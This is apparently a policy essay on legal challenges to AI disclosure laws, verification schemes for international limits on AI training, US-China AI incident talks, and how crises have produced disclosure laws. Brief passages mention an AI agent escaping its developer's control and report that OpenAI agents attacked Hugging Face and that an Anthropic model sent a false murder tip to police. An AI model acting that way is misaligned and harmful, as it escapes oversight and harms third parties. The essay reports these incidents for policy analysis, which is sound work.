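*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) shows how a reporting law can fail. California required large social media companies to report twice a year on how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, accepted that a company's existing policies might be commercial speech. But it held that requiring a company to explain its views on these contested categories probably compelled noncommercial speech, and that the law would probably fail strict scrutiny. It suggested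 that the state could instead have required companies to disclose only whether they moderated each category. California later agreed not to enforce the disputed parts.

The same court drew a similar line on 9 November 2026 in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a challenge to two California climate laws. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains how the judges divided the requirements:

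- Companies probably have to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy, because these are facts that matter to investors.
- California probably can't make them report emissions by their suppliers and customers, because those concern other people's conduct.
- It probably can't make them publish assessments of their financial risk from climate change either, because these call for what the court described as "subjective ideological assessments".

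The climate risk assessments are the closest parallel to AI disclosure. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court objected that companies would have to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and say how climate change should affect their strategy. An AI company required to estimate how likely its model is to help kill 50 people would also have to make a prediction on a politically contested subject.

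There is a reasonable case for requiring AI developers to disclose risks. Listed companies have described their main business risks to investors for decades, and courts have generally tolerated it. A developer also knows far more about its own model than a retailer knows about the future climate. But scientific disagreement can weaken a disclosure rule. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit blocked California from requiring a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate, largely because regulators disagreed about whether it causes cancer. Experts disagree at least as much about catastrophic risk from AI, so a rule requiring developers to warn of it could fail for the same reason.

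The state's evidence also matters. In *Sanchez*, the court credited studies finding that emissions fell by about 7% to 8% when companies had to report them. The court rejected California's separate claim that the law prevented misleading statements, because the record did not show that companies routinely made them. A state defending an AI law could point to the inconsistent reporting that California's legislature found in 2025. It would have more trouble proving that disclosure prevents AI catastrophes, because there have been none so far.

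*Sanchez* is a preliminary, two-to-one ruling. The National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) notes that the dissenting judge, Mark Bennett, would have blocked all emissions reporting under the law. He argued that information does not become commercial speech merely because investors might find it useful. The trial court must also decide whether the valid parts of the law can stand without the invalid part. Legislators who require both factual reports and opinions in one AI bill therefore risk losing both requirements.

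### xAI's suit over training data

The best-known challenge to an AI disclosure law is to California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026. The law requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data they used to train any generative AI system available to Californians, including where the data came from and whether it contains copyrighted material. Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* describes the company's claims, under three constitutional amendments, that the law compelled speech, took its trade secrets and was too vague to follow.

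On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* calls this the first federal ruling to uphold a state AI transparency law, though the judge decided only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. He treated the summary as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that xAI came closest to succeeding on its speech claim.

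xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California received support from an organisation that often opposes governments over free speech. In a brief described in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, the institute argued that states should have substantial leeway to require accurate, useful information about commercial products.

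A Ninth Circuit panel heard the appeal on 18 November. The judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case and cited the court's recent decisions on climate and drug-price disclosure, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. Judges' questions don't always predict their votes. AB 2013 remains enforceable unless the panel reverses Bernal's decision.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reported in July that legal experts feared a broad ruling for xAI in the appeal could nullify other transparency laws. For example, if the court applied strict scrutiny to every disclosure outside an advertisement, SB 53 would be at serious risk of being struck down. No appeals court appears to have ruled on SB 53. A narrow ruling for California would leave open the hardest question about that law, which is whether a state can make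 companies summarize how they assessed catastrophic risk, because AB 2013 requires only facts about what went into a model. Ninth Circuit rulings also don't bind federal courts in New York or Illinois.

### When disclosure takes a trade secret

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency safety data in order to sell pesticides, and the agency wanted to publish some of the data and use it when judging competitors' products. The Court's ruling on each set of data depended on what protection the law guaranteed when Monsanto submitted it.

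| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said then | Was disclosure a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | Gave no guarantee of secrecy | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Promised to protect data marked as trade secrets | Yes, if disclosure broke that promise |
| After September 1978 | Warned that the agency could use and disclose data | No |

Advance notice therefore protects the government, because a company that knows the terms and submits its data anyway can't reasonably expect secrecy. If the government promises confidentiality, however, it may have to pay for breaking that promise. If Congress promised to keep incident reports secret and later wanted to publish them, it would be much safer to publish only those submitted after the rule changed. Monsanto's remedy was compensation, so even a successful claim would not necessarily have kept the data secret.

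Notice may protect a disclosure law for AI less than it protected the one for pesticides. Monsanto received a licence to sell a dangerous product in exchange for its data, whereas no American law requires a licence to sell an AI model. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a comparable government benefit. In 2002, a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made tobacco companies' ingredient lists public. The court did not accept that the right to sell cigarettes in the state was a fair exchange for the companies' recipes.

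The Ninth Circuit has been friendlier to disclosure. Oregon requires drug companies to report how they set certain prices, and lets the state publish a trade secret if the public interest requires it. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), all three judges rejected the drug industry's claim that this public-interest exception was unconstitutional in every case. Even Judge Carlos Bea, who thought one of the reporting requirements violated free speech, agreed that Oregon's long-standing exception undermined any reasonable expectation of absolute secrecy. The industry group PhRMA (2026) complained in its petition to the Supreme Court that under this reasoning a manufacturer could never bring a takings claim. That seems overstated, because the court rejected only a challenge to the whole exception, and a company could still object when the state tried to publish a particular secret.

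Oregon also shows how companies can use trade-secret exceptions to keep reported information from the public. According to the trial court's opinion in *PhRMA v. Stolfi*, by May 2020 companies had filed 1,112 reports containing 4,865 trade-secret claims, an average of more than four per report. The state had not published any of the information they claimed. An AI law with the same exception would need staff who could reject weak claims, or the public version of each report might contain very little.

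xAI's takings claim had a simpler problem. As PPC Land explains, it had not identified its supposed secrets precisely enough to separate them from general knowledge in the field. For instance, it had not said that its methods of cleaning data were distinctive. Judge Bernal accepted that a dataset might be a trade secret in principle. A better-prepared company might therefore do better, especially since AB 2013 has no general exception for trade secrets. SB 53 lets companies redact them, so a takings claim against it would be weaker.

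### Inspection without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment protects offices and business records from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that the Labor Department's safety inspectors needed a warrant to enter a plumbing and electrical business in Idaho. Such a warrant is fairly easy to get, because inspectors need no evidence that the business has broken the law if they chose it under a neutral plan, such as one that covers every firm in an industry in turn.

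An agency that wants records can also issue an administrative subpoena, a written demand that the company can contest before a judge. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down an ordinance that let police read hotel guest lists on the spot. Hotel owners who refused could be arrested without first having a chance to ask a neutral decision-maker whether the demand was lawful. An AI law that fined companies for refusing to hand over records immediately could fail for the same reason.

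Courts treat closely regulated industries differently, because anyone who enters such a business knows that officials will inspect it. Under *New York v. Burger* (1987), inspectors in these industries can do without a warrant if the law meets three conditions:

1. The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
2. Inspections without a warrant are necessary for the regulation to work.
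3. The law tells owners to expect regular inspections and limits when, where and what officials can inspect.

By 2015 the Supreme Court had recognised only four closely regulated industries: alcohol, firearms, mining and car scrapyards. In *Patel* it said that hotels were not one because nothing inherent in running a hotel poses a clear and significant risk to the public. Frontier AI developers might pose such a risk, and some of them say so. They lack a long history of regulation, but that may not disqualify them. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the Court warned against relying on history alone, because a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could then never qualify.

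No court has decided whether AI development is a closely regulated industry. Even if it is, *Burger* fits scheduled visits better than daily access by an on-site examiner who can read anything. Nuclear power plants have resident inspectors with the same access as regular employees, but plant operators accept them as a condition of a required federal licence. Congress could create a similar licence for AI. It could also try to require examiners as a condition of federal contracts, though courts limit the rights that a government can ask people to give up in exchange for a benefit.

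Companies can also consent to inspection, as Anthropic did when it gave METR's researchers office space. It is less clear whether a private audit required by law counts as a government search. Illinois lets the developer choose its auditor and control how the auditor reads sensitive documents, which makes the audit less like one. But a judge could still decide that the auditor is acting for the state, because the state requires the company to admit an auditor.

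### The European approach

In the European Union, companies have less room to refuse. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request for information or gives a misleading answer, and it can ask for access to a model and its source code. The AI Act requires officials to request only what is strictly necessary, protect trade secrets and keep the information secure. This resembles the trade-off in *Monsanto*, in which a company gives up a secret to an agency but not to its competitors.

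European companies have rights to free expression, property and the freedom to run a business. Courts weigh these rights against the public purpose of a law and ask whether the burden is proportionate, so a duty to state an opinion faces nothing quite like American strict scrutiny. Developers who follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice explain to regulators why they consider a model's remaining risks acceptable.

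In competition cases, the EU's Court of Justice has held since *Orkem* (1989) that the European Commission can demand facts and existing documents but cannot force a company to admit that it broke the law. AI developers may argue that the same limit applies to them. The Commission's powers to enforce AI rules are so new that courts have had little time to test them.

European law could also weaken trade-secret claims in America. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and a company cannot plausibly claim in a California court that information it has published in Europe is secret. However, the European and Californian summaries need not contain the same details.

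### Four demands on a developer

The table applies the three American arguments to four things a law might require.

| Demand | Free speech | Trade secrets | Search | State of the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Probably lawful if the company describes its own policy | Little risk if it can redact | No issue | Well supported for other products; still contested for AI |
| Report an incident confidentially | Probably lawful if limited to facts | Little risk if officials keep the report secret | No issue | The safest of the four, though not tested for AI |
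| State an opinion on catastrophic risk | May face strict scrutiny | Little risk if the opinion is general | No issue | Contested, and *Sanchez* makes it riskier |
| Admit a resident examiner | Little risk | Little risk if the examiner keeps secrets | Needs consent, a licence condition or a carefully limited law | Undecided for AI |

SB 53's safety plan has an advantage in court that its critics consider a weakness. The company chooses its own methods and thresholds, so the state isn't making it endorse an official view of AI risk. A stronger law that prescribed what every plan had to say about catastrophe would be easier to attack under *X Corp.*

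A requirement to file confidential incident reports is most likely to survive a legal challenge when the reports cover what the company's own model did, when the company noticed and whom it told. *Sanchez* suggests that a duty to report what customers do with a model would be harder to defend, because the company would be describing other people's conduct. Confidentiality helps, but courts may still strike down a confidential reporting rule. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule requiring charities to give the state their major donors' names in confidence. The state had demanded far more names than it used. That case concerned freedom of association, but a court could raise a similar objection if an agency collected thousands of AI reports and read few of them.

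No court has decided whether the usual justification for compelling factual disclosures covers reports on unreleased AI models. Judges often justify these disclosures by pointing to a sale or an investment that the facts could inform, but a company may never sell a model it uses internally. A state could argue that investors care about such models, or that a private report to a safety regulator is more like a tax return than an advertisement. These arguments are plausible, but they would be easier to defend if the report contained only facts.

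A Lawfare article argues that AI transparency laws remain viable but that drafting choices matter more than many policymakers assume. A cautious drafter would therefore require companies to report the date, method and score of each test for hacking ability, but not how dangerous they consider the model. Such a requirement is easier to defend, and the resulting reports are easier to check. However, the reports may omit what officials most need to know, such as whether the company's own researchers are frightened by the scores.

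Legislators can recover some of that information in other ways. Officials can publish their own conclusions from the facts, since the First Amendment does not stop a government from stating its opinion. That requires experts, whom CAISI has struggled to hire. Officials could also demand risk assessments a company has already written for its own use. Judges are less likely to treat handing over an existing document as compelled speech, but a company that expected such demands might tell its researchers to write less down.

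## Monitoring between rival states

Courts decide what a government can demand from companies on its own territory, but no court can make a rival government open its laboratories. If the United States stopped training its largest models and China secretly continued, China could end up with better tools for hacking and war. Chinese officials have the same worry about the United States. Two governments that would both gain from restraint are in much the same position as two developers that would both gain from disclosure, except that no legislature can fine the government that cheats, so each would have to let the other monitor it.

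### How much inspectors have to see

Rivals seldom agree to let each other watch. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020):

1. Two rivals would both be better off if neither built a weapon, because both would save the cost.
2. Each will hold back only if it can tell whether the other is cheating, so they need some form of monitoring.
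3. Monitoring also reveals things that would help in an attack, such as where weapons are and how well the other side protects them.
4. An agreement is therefore possible only if the access needed to detect cheating is less than the access that would endanger the inspected state.

American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, after the Gulf War. Yet Iraq spent years obstructing the United Nations inspectors who could have confirmed this. It feared, with some reason, that the inspectors were helping its enemies. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services.

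Inspections of AI data centres could reveal more than a state is willing to show a rival. Suppose two countries ban training runs above a certain size, and one of them has 100 data centres large enough to break the ban. Inspectors who choose sites at random would have to visit 50 for a 50% chance of finding a single illegal run. The inspected government will accept at most 30 visits, because each one shows a rival where the machines are and how to sabotage them, so the two sides can't agree. But if electricity records ruled out 60 of the sites, inspectors would have the same chance after visiting 20 of the other 40, and the two sides could settle on any number of visits from 20 to 30.

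As training becomes more efficient, a government could break the ban using smaller data centres, so inspectors would have more sites to check. If it could close some sites to inspectors, it would put any illegal training run in one of them.

Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that states find it hardest to agree on inspections when a technology's civilian and military uses look alike and when both the economy and the armed forces depend on it. AI meets both conditions. The same chips can answer customers' questions and plan air strikes, so an inspector who looks closely enough to tell which they are doing will also learn about any military plans.

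Checking capabilities would expose even more than checking chips. To confirm a rival's claim that its best model could not break into power stations, inspectors would have to test the model, and they would learn which defences it could beat. Even if the model failed the test, they could not be sure that it lacked the skill. Within a country, a report on capabilities is a lighter demand than continuous monitoring of computing, but between rivals it is probably the heavier one.

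### Nuclear, biological and chemical inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Before 1991 it inspected Iraq regularly, but mainly checked material that Iraq had declared. After the Gulf War, inspectors found a secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at the Tuwaitha research centre, where inspectors had been visiting other buildings for years.

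In response, the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. A country that adopts it has to declare much more, including the manufacture of centrifuge parts and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can usually visit on 24 hours' notice and take swabs that pick up microscopic traces of enriched uranium. In exchange, the country can ask for "managed access", which lets it protect commercial secrets and sensitive designs as long as inspectors can still do their job.

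More than 140 countries have brought an Additional Protocol with the IAEA into force, so states will sometimes accept intrusive inspection once a scandal has shown that the old system failed. But most of those countries had already renounced nuclear weapons and had no arsenal to expose. The American protocol lets the United States exclude activities of direct significance to its national security. Brazil has not adopted one, and in 2004 it screened its centrifuges from IAEA inspectors to protect what it called commercial secrets. In AI, the United States and China resemble the nuclear-armed states, which kept inspectors away from their most sensitive activities.

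The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built an enormous weapons programme. Member states began negotiating an inspection protocol in 1995, and by 2001 they had a draft of about 210 pages that would have required them to declare certain laboratories and factories and admit visitors.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. He told the other delegations that it would not improve verification of compliance and would put security and business secrets at risk. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, he thought inspectors would see too little to detect cheating but enough to expose those secrets. Several American allies considered the draft imperfect but worth having.

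Drug companies had opposed routine visits because a sample, or even a look at the equipment, could reveal a valuable production method. The US government also had secrets. That September, the *New York Times* reported that American agencies had copied a Soviet germ bomb and built a small germ factory from commercial equipment to study the threat. Officials called this work defensive, but a foreign inspector might have had trouble telling it from an offensive programme.

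Within weeks, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States. The attacks increased fear of biological weapons and might have revived the protocol, but the objections to inspection had not changed, and in December the American delegation proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate.

Negotiators had more success with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. The American chemical industry's main trade association advised the negotiators for years, and companies opened their plants for trial inspections. Negotiators used much of this experience to write the treaty's confidentiality rules, which limit what inspectors can record and who can read it.

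The industry had good reasons to help. It did not want the public to associate it with poison gas, and the treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined it. The association estimated that American companies could lose $600 million a year in exports if the Senate refused to ratify. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26.

Inspectors confirmed in 2023 that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed every stockpile they had declared. The record on undeclared weapons is worse. Syria joined in 2013 and used sarin again in 2017. Any member can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another country, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years. A US law also lets the president refuse such an inspection on national security grounds.

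Chemical weapons are easier to inspect for than biological ones because an army needs tonnes of them, while a laboratory can grow a dangerous bacterium from a tiny sample and sterilise the equipment afterwards. AI has features of both. A frontier training run needs a huge building and a great deal of electricity, but anyone with access to the finished model can copy it onto a portable drive. The most ambitious plans for monitoring AI therefore concentrate on training.

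### A plan that could support a halt

Barnett sets out one such plan in *The Closing Window*, building on an earlier proposal for an international agreement:

1. Governments ban training runs above a set amount of computing.
2. They find existing AI chips and move every cluster above a certain size into monitored data centres.
3. They track the output of chip factories, so that new chips go only to those data centres.
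4. Monitoring devices check that the chips are not carrying out a banned training run, and guard against tampering.
5. Governments restrict research that would make the ban easier to evade, such as methods for splitting a training run among many small sites.
6. Each state lets the others verify all of this.

The plan takes advantage of the fact that a handful of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips and relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. People could keep using existing models that were not catastrophically dangerous. Barnett thinks new chips should also work only if they report their location.

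Checking what chips are used for is less certain. Ideally, a device would distinguish training from ordinary use and reveal nothing else. If governments did not trust the devices, a state might have to show its rivals everything its chips were doing. As a last resort, it could switch the chips off and let foreign inspectors confirm that the power was off, but it would also lose the economic benefit of its existing models.

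Barnett wants controls in place before anyone trains a dangerous model, because enforcing them becomes much harder afterwards. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The leading open models are about one terabyte in size, and nobody knows how to prove to another country that every copy of a model is gone. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would therefore have to watch even small clusters.

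Inspectors could check compliance with limits on research by interviewing scientists regularly. Barnett argues that few people can advance the most capable systems, so a state would find it hard to recruit them for a secret programme without anyone noticing. This scarcity would help inspectors much less if AI systems could do the research themselves.

He lists five political obstacles, and rates how hard each would be to undo.

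| Obstacle | How it could block an agreement | Barnett's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on AI and public support for it | Voters and investors count on further progress | Difficult to reverse |
| Influence of AI companies | Companies lobby against limits, perhaps with persuasive AI of their own | Reversible |
| Refusal of international verification | Governments will not open military data centres or secret research | Reversible |
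| Weak enforcement | States doubt that anyone would punish a cheat | Reversible |
| Geopolitical change | More countries build advanced AI, or the US and China go to war | Difficult to reverse |

Coe and Vaynman's argument implies that the obstacle to monitoring will be states refusing verification. Barnett thinks leaders are unlikely to accept such intrusive checks today but might if they came to see them as the only way to avoid a catastrophic race. Several of the technical problems he describes would make refusal more likely. For instance, if developers learned to train large models across scattered sites, inspectors would need access to many more buildings.

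One precedent is START, the series of treaties under which Washington and Moscow inspected each other's nuclear forces despite deep distrust. The last of them, New START, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, and the host could cover its warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. AI monitoring would need a similar way for inspectors to check a system without learning how it was built. START is a weaker precedent for AI than it seems, because missiles are large and, unlike AI models, can't be copied.

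Barnett writes for readers who want governments to keep the option of a halt, so his plan requires much more certainty than a reporting law would. He accepts that comprehensive monitoring of training may not be directly useful for a system that relies on legal liability or company reports. His plan is best read as a discouraging estimate of what a verified halt would take.

### Lighter proposals

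A less demanding approach begins with countries that already trust each other. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes building up from national laws. Developers would notify their own government before a very large training run, and data centres would report how their chips were used. An international agency would check that national systems met a common standard. Countries without a certified system could not import the most advanced chips. The United States and its allies would eventually carry out the largest training runs together, and agreements with adversaries would come last.

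Belfield also describes a possible equivalent of the warhead covers. An auditor sends a mathematical challenge to chips chosen at random, and a chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. If this worked reliably, inspectors could detect more undeclared training while exposing less of the inspected state's work, as an agreement between rivals requires.

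Allies can tolerate more inspection because they have less to fear from each other. The chip agreement would also give countries a commercial reason to join, much as the trade restrictions in the Chemical Weapons Convention did. Belfield points out that many of the steps in making AI chips have only one to three suppliers, while each of the nuclear goods under comparable controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

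The incentive is weakest for China, whose participation matters most. On 20 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that China was placing few orders for the best Nvidia chip it is allowed to buy because it was trying to develop its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. If he is right, the threat of losing access to chips still has some force, but it weakens as Chinese chipmakers progress.

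China also objects to such arrangements. When the United States signed an AI supply chain agreement with nine other countries in November, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman criticised closed and exclusive "small circles" (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). An allied scheme might improve monitoring among its members but make an agreement with China harder to reach.

Britain wants to begin with a looser group. It takes over the presidency of the G20, a forum of major economies, in December, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to agree an AI safety "pact" at the leaders' summit in Manchester in November 2027. One person familiar with the discussions compared the approach to a "coalition of the willing", according to *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, enikos.gr's summary of a Politico article. Few people know what the pact would contain, and it would need American and Chinese support.

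Barnett suggests a more modest first step, in which the United States and China tell each other where their main AI data centres are and how capable their internal models have become. Sharing the locations would be fairly safe, since satellites can already spot the largest sites. Updates on internal models would be much more sensitive, and neither side could easily check them.

The least demanding proposal is for states to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Washington and Moscow have had a similar agreement for missiles since 1988. Each announces launches of long-range ballistic missiles at least 24 hours ahead, with the launch site and the expected area of impact. This reduces the danger that one side will mistake a test for an attack, while revealing little about how well the missile works.

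A warning that an AI agent has escaped its developer's control would serve the same purpose, because such an agent can look like a foreign hacker. The warning would be harder to trust than notice of a missile launch, which satellites can confirm. A government that had deliberately hacked a rival could claim that a commercial AI agent had done it by accident.

### The US-China talks

The United States and China have agreed in principle to exchange such warnings. Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led a first exchange on AI in September, before a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in Washington. The two governments then announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

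The United States and China left open most of the details of their channel for communicating about AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify a warning or what information the two sides would share. In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

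Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different thresholds for a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent that gained unauthorised access to websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. If the victim had been in the other country, many of the year's incidents could have led to a warning under Triolo's threshold, but few would have under Chan's.

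Neither government appears to have publicly offered to disclose what its models can do. Bessent came closest on 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would cover testing methods, which a government can share without revealing any results. It could still make results easier to compare later, if the two countries tested in similar ways.

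Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. It is hard to see how an outsider could, since an inspector would need to watch commanders make decisions, which no army would allow a rival to do.

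Trump's position is unclear. At the summit he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. But he also said he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Days before the meeting, his administration had tightened controls on chip exports and on Chinese companies' access to rented computing power abroad.

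The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Neither government appears to have published results by early December. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are likely to take up much of their time.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the limit of what relations between the two countries allow. He argued that China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes any cooperation harder. The outcome of the Shenzhen meeting was consistent with his view. The two governments have found it easiest to agree on measures that reveal almost nothing, as one would expect from Coe and Vaynman's argument.

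### Acting without a treaty

A government can require reports from its own developers without a treaty. The incident channel depends on domestic reporting rules, because Washington can't warn Beijing about an escaped agent if the developer hasn't told Washington. Triolo told VOA that both countries would need to make their major AI companies report serious incidents to them before they could agree on when to notify each other.

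A country that requires reporting also gets much of the benefit itself. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, another company with a large American presence, and Anthropic's model sent its false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. American officials would have had reason to want prompt reports of these incidents whatever China did. Barnett, who cares most about an international agreement, also recommends that governments require domestic reports on capabilities, incidents and stocks of chips, partly because governments need to know when a model is becoming dangerous enough to justify restraint.

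Domestic records would make a later treaty easier to verify. A country under full IAEA safeguards must keep accounts of its nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors check those accounts instead of starting from nothing. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention collect declarations from their companies and pass them on. If the United States already knew how many AI chips each data centre held and how much computing power the largest training runs used, it could make a credible declaration within months of signing an agreement.

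China can also gain from American reporting rules without adopting its own. Its spies might steal the reports, and its developers would learn from public ones what their competitors had achieved. These risks are good reasons to keep the most sensitive reports confidential and store them securely, but weaker reasons to have no reports, since spies can already look for the same information on American developers' computers.

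Bessent argues that American laboratories need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. American developers might lose that lead if they had to limit how much of their research they handed to AI systems and China ignored the limit, so Congress would have good reason to ask for a way to verify China's compliance first. If a law only required developers to report the amount, American officials would learn just as much from the reports whether or not China had a similar law.

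## How crises have produced disclosure laws

Domestic reporting rules need no treaty, but legislators have often passed them only after a disaster. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) traces a series of American disclosure laws to crises. For example, Congress made factories report their toxic pollution after a chemical leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, and it tightened the rules on company accounts after the energy trader Enron collapsed. Other disasters have produced no disclosure law, and at least one led to more secrecy.

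### Focusing events and policy windows

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland called such disasters focusing events. He defined them as sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or reveal that greater harm is possible. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and the public learns of the event at almost the same time as officials do, so officials have little chance to manage the news.

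John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains that a measure can pass when people want a problem solved, someone has a worked-out proposal, and the political mood is favourable. These conditions coincide only for a short period, which Kingdon called a policy window. Advocates usually write their proposals well before the window opens, then wait for a problem to attach them to.

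An American tyre scandal in 2000 went through the whole sequence:

1. A harm becomes visible. Firestone tyres came apart on Ford Explorers, which then rolled over. Hundreds of people died, and Firestone recalled millions of tyres in August.
2. People blame secrecy. In September, congressional hearings examined why Ford had replaced similar tyres in Saudi Arabia a year earlier without telling American regulators.
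3. Someone attaches a ready-made proposal. Regulators had suggested rating each car model's risk of rolling over in June, before the recall.
4. Opponents find open resistance costly. Carmakers had lobbied against a rollover standard for a generation, but in October Congress passed a law, the TREAD Act, that required rollover tests and reports of foreign recalls.
5. Attention fades. In 2003, long after the hearings, regulators decided to keep much of the new data on complaints and warranty claims confidential.

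The ratings still seem to have worked. Fung and colleagues report that the number of models earning only one or two stars out of five fell from 30 in 2001 to one in 2005. Carmakers also began fitting technology that prevents rollovers, which weakened their case against a safety standard. In 2005, Congress ordered regulators to write one.

### Harm, demonstration and proof of silence

A crisis can present legislators with actual harm, a demonstration of what could happen, or proof that someone knew of a danger and said nothing. Many crises combine these, but each tends to suggest a different remedy.

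Harm alone often leads to safety standards and compensation. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska in 1989, Congress ended a long deadlock and passed the Oil Pollution Act. Its main provisions required tankers to have double hulls and made shipowners pay more for spills. Everyone could see the oil, so a duty to disclose it would have added little.

A demonstration can get a particular fault fixed without producing a law. In July 2015 two researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet while a journalist was driving it. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles within days. Two senators introduced a bill that would have put a label on new cars rating their protection against hacking, but Congress never passed it. Bloomberg reported that the company had known of the flaw for 18 months before it told regulators. But the hack had injured nobody,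 so no victims could testify about harm from the delay.

Proof that companies withheld information is most likely to lead to a disclosure law when there are also victims. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2002) recounts how the value of stocks on the New York Stock Exchange fell by 83% between the crash of October 1929 and 1932. Congress did not pass the laws that still govern company accounts until 1933 and 1934, after hearings had exposed inflated earnings and secret deals at J.P. Morgan and other banks. A new president who favoured disclosure also helped.

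A disclosure law fits this kind of scandal because it requires what the culprits failed to do. Legislators do not have to agree on how safe a product should be, only that buyers or officials should have known what the company knew. Companies can hardly claim that information already in their files is too expensive to collect. They also cannot easily argue for voluntary disclosure, which has just failed.

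If nobody knew of the danger, a disclosure law is a weaker remedy unless it also requires companies to run tests.

### Bhopal and the Toxics Release Inventory

On the night of 2 December 1984, a pesticide plant owned by Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary leaked methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas, over Bhopal. Americans saw the disaster mainly as a sign of what could happen at home, because Union Carbide made the same chemical at a plant in Institute, West Virginia. In August 1985 that plant leaked a different chemical and sent more than 100 people to hospital.

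Labour unions and environmental groups had already been campaigning since the 1970s for a right to know about dangerous chemicals, and Philadelphia, Cincinnati and several Californian cities had passed disclosure rules. In October 1986 Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. Most of it concerned preparing for chemical accidents, but a small part created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of how much of each listed chemical every large factory released in a year.

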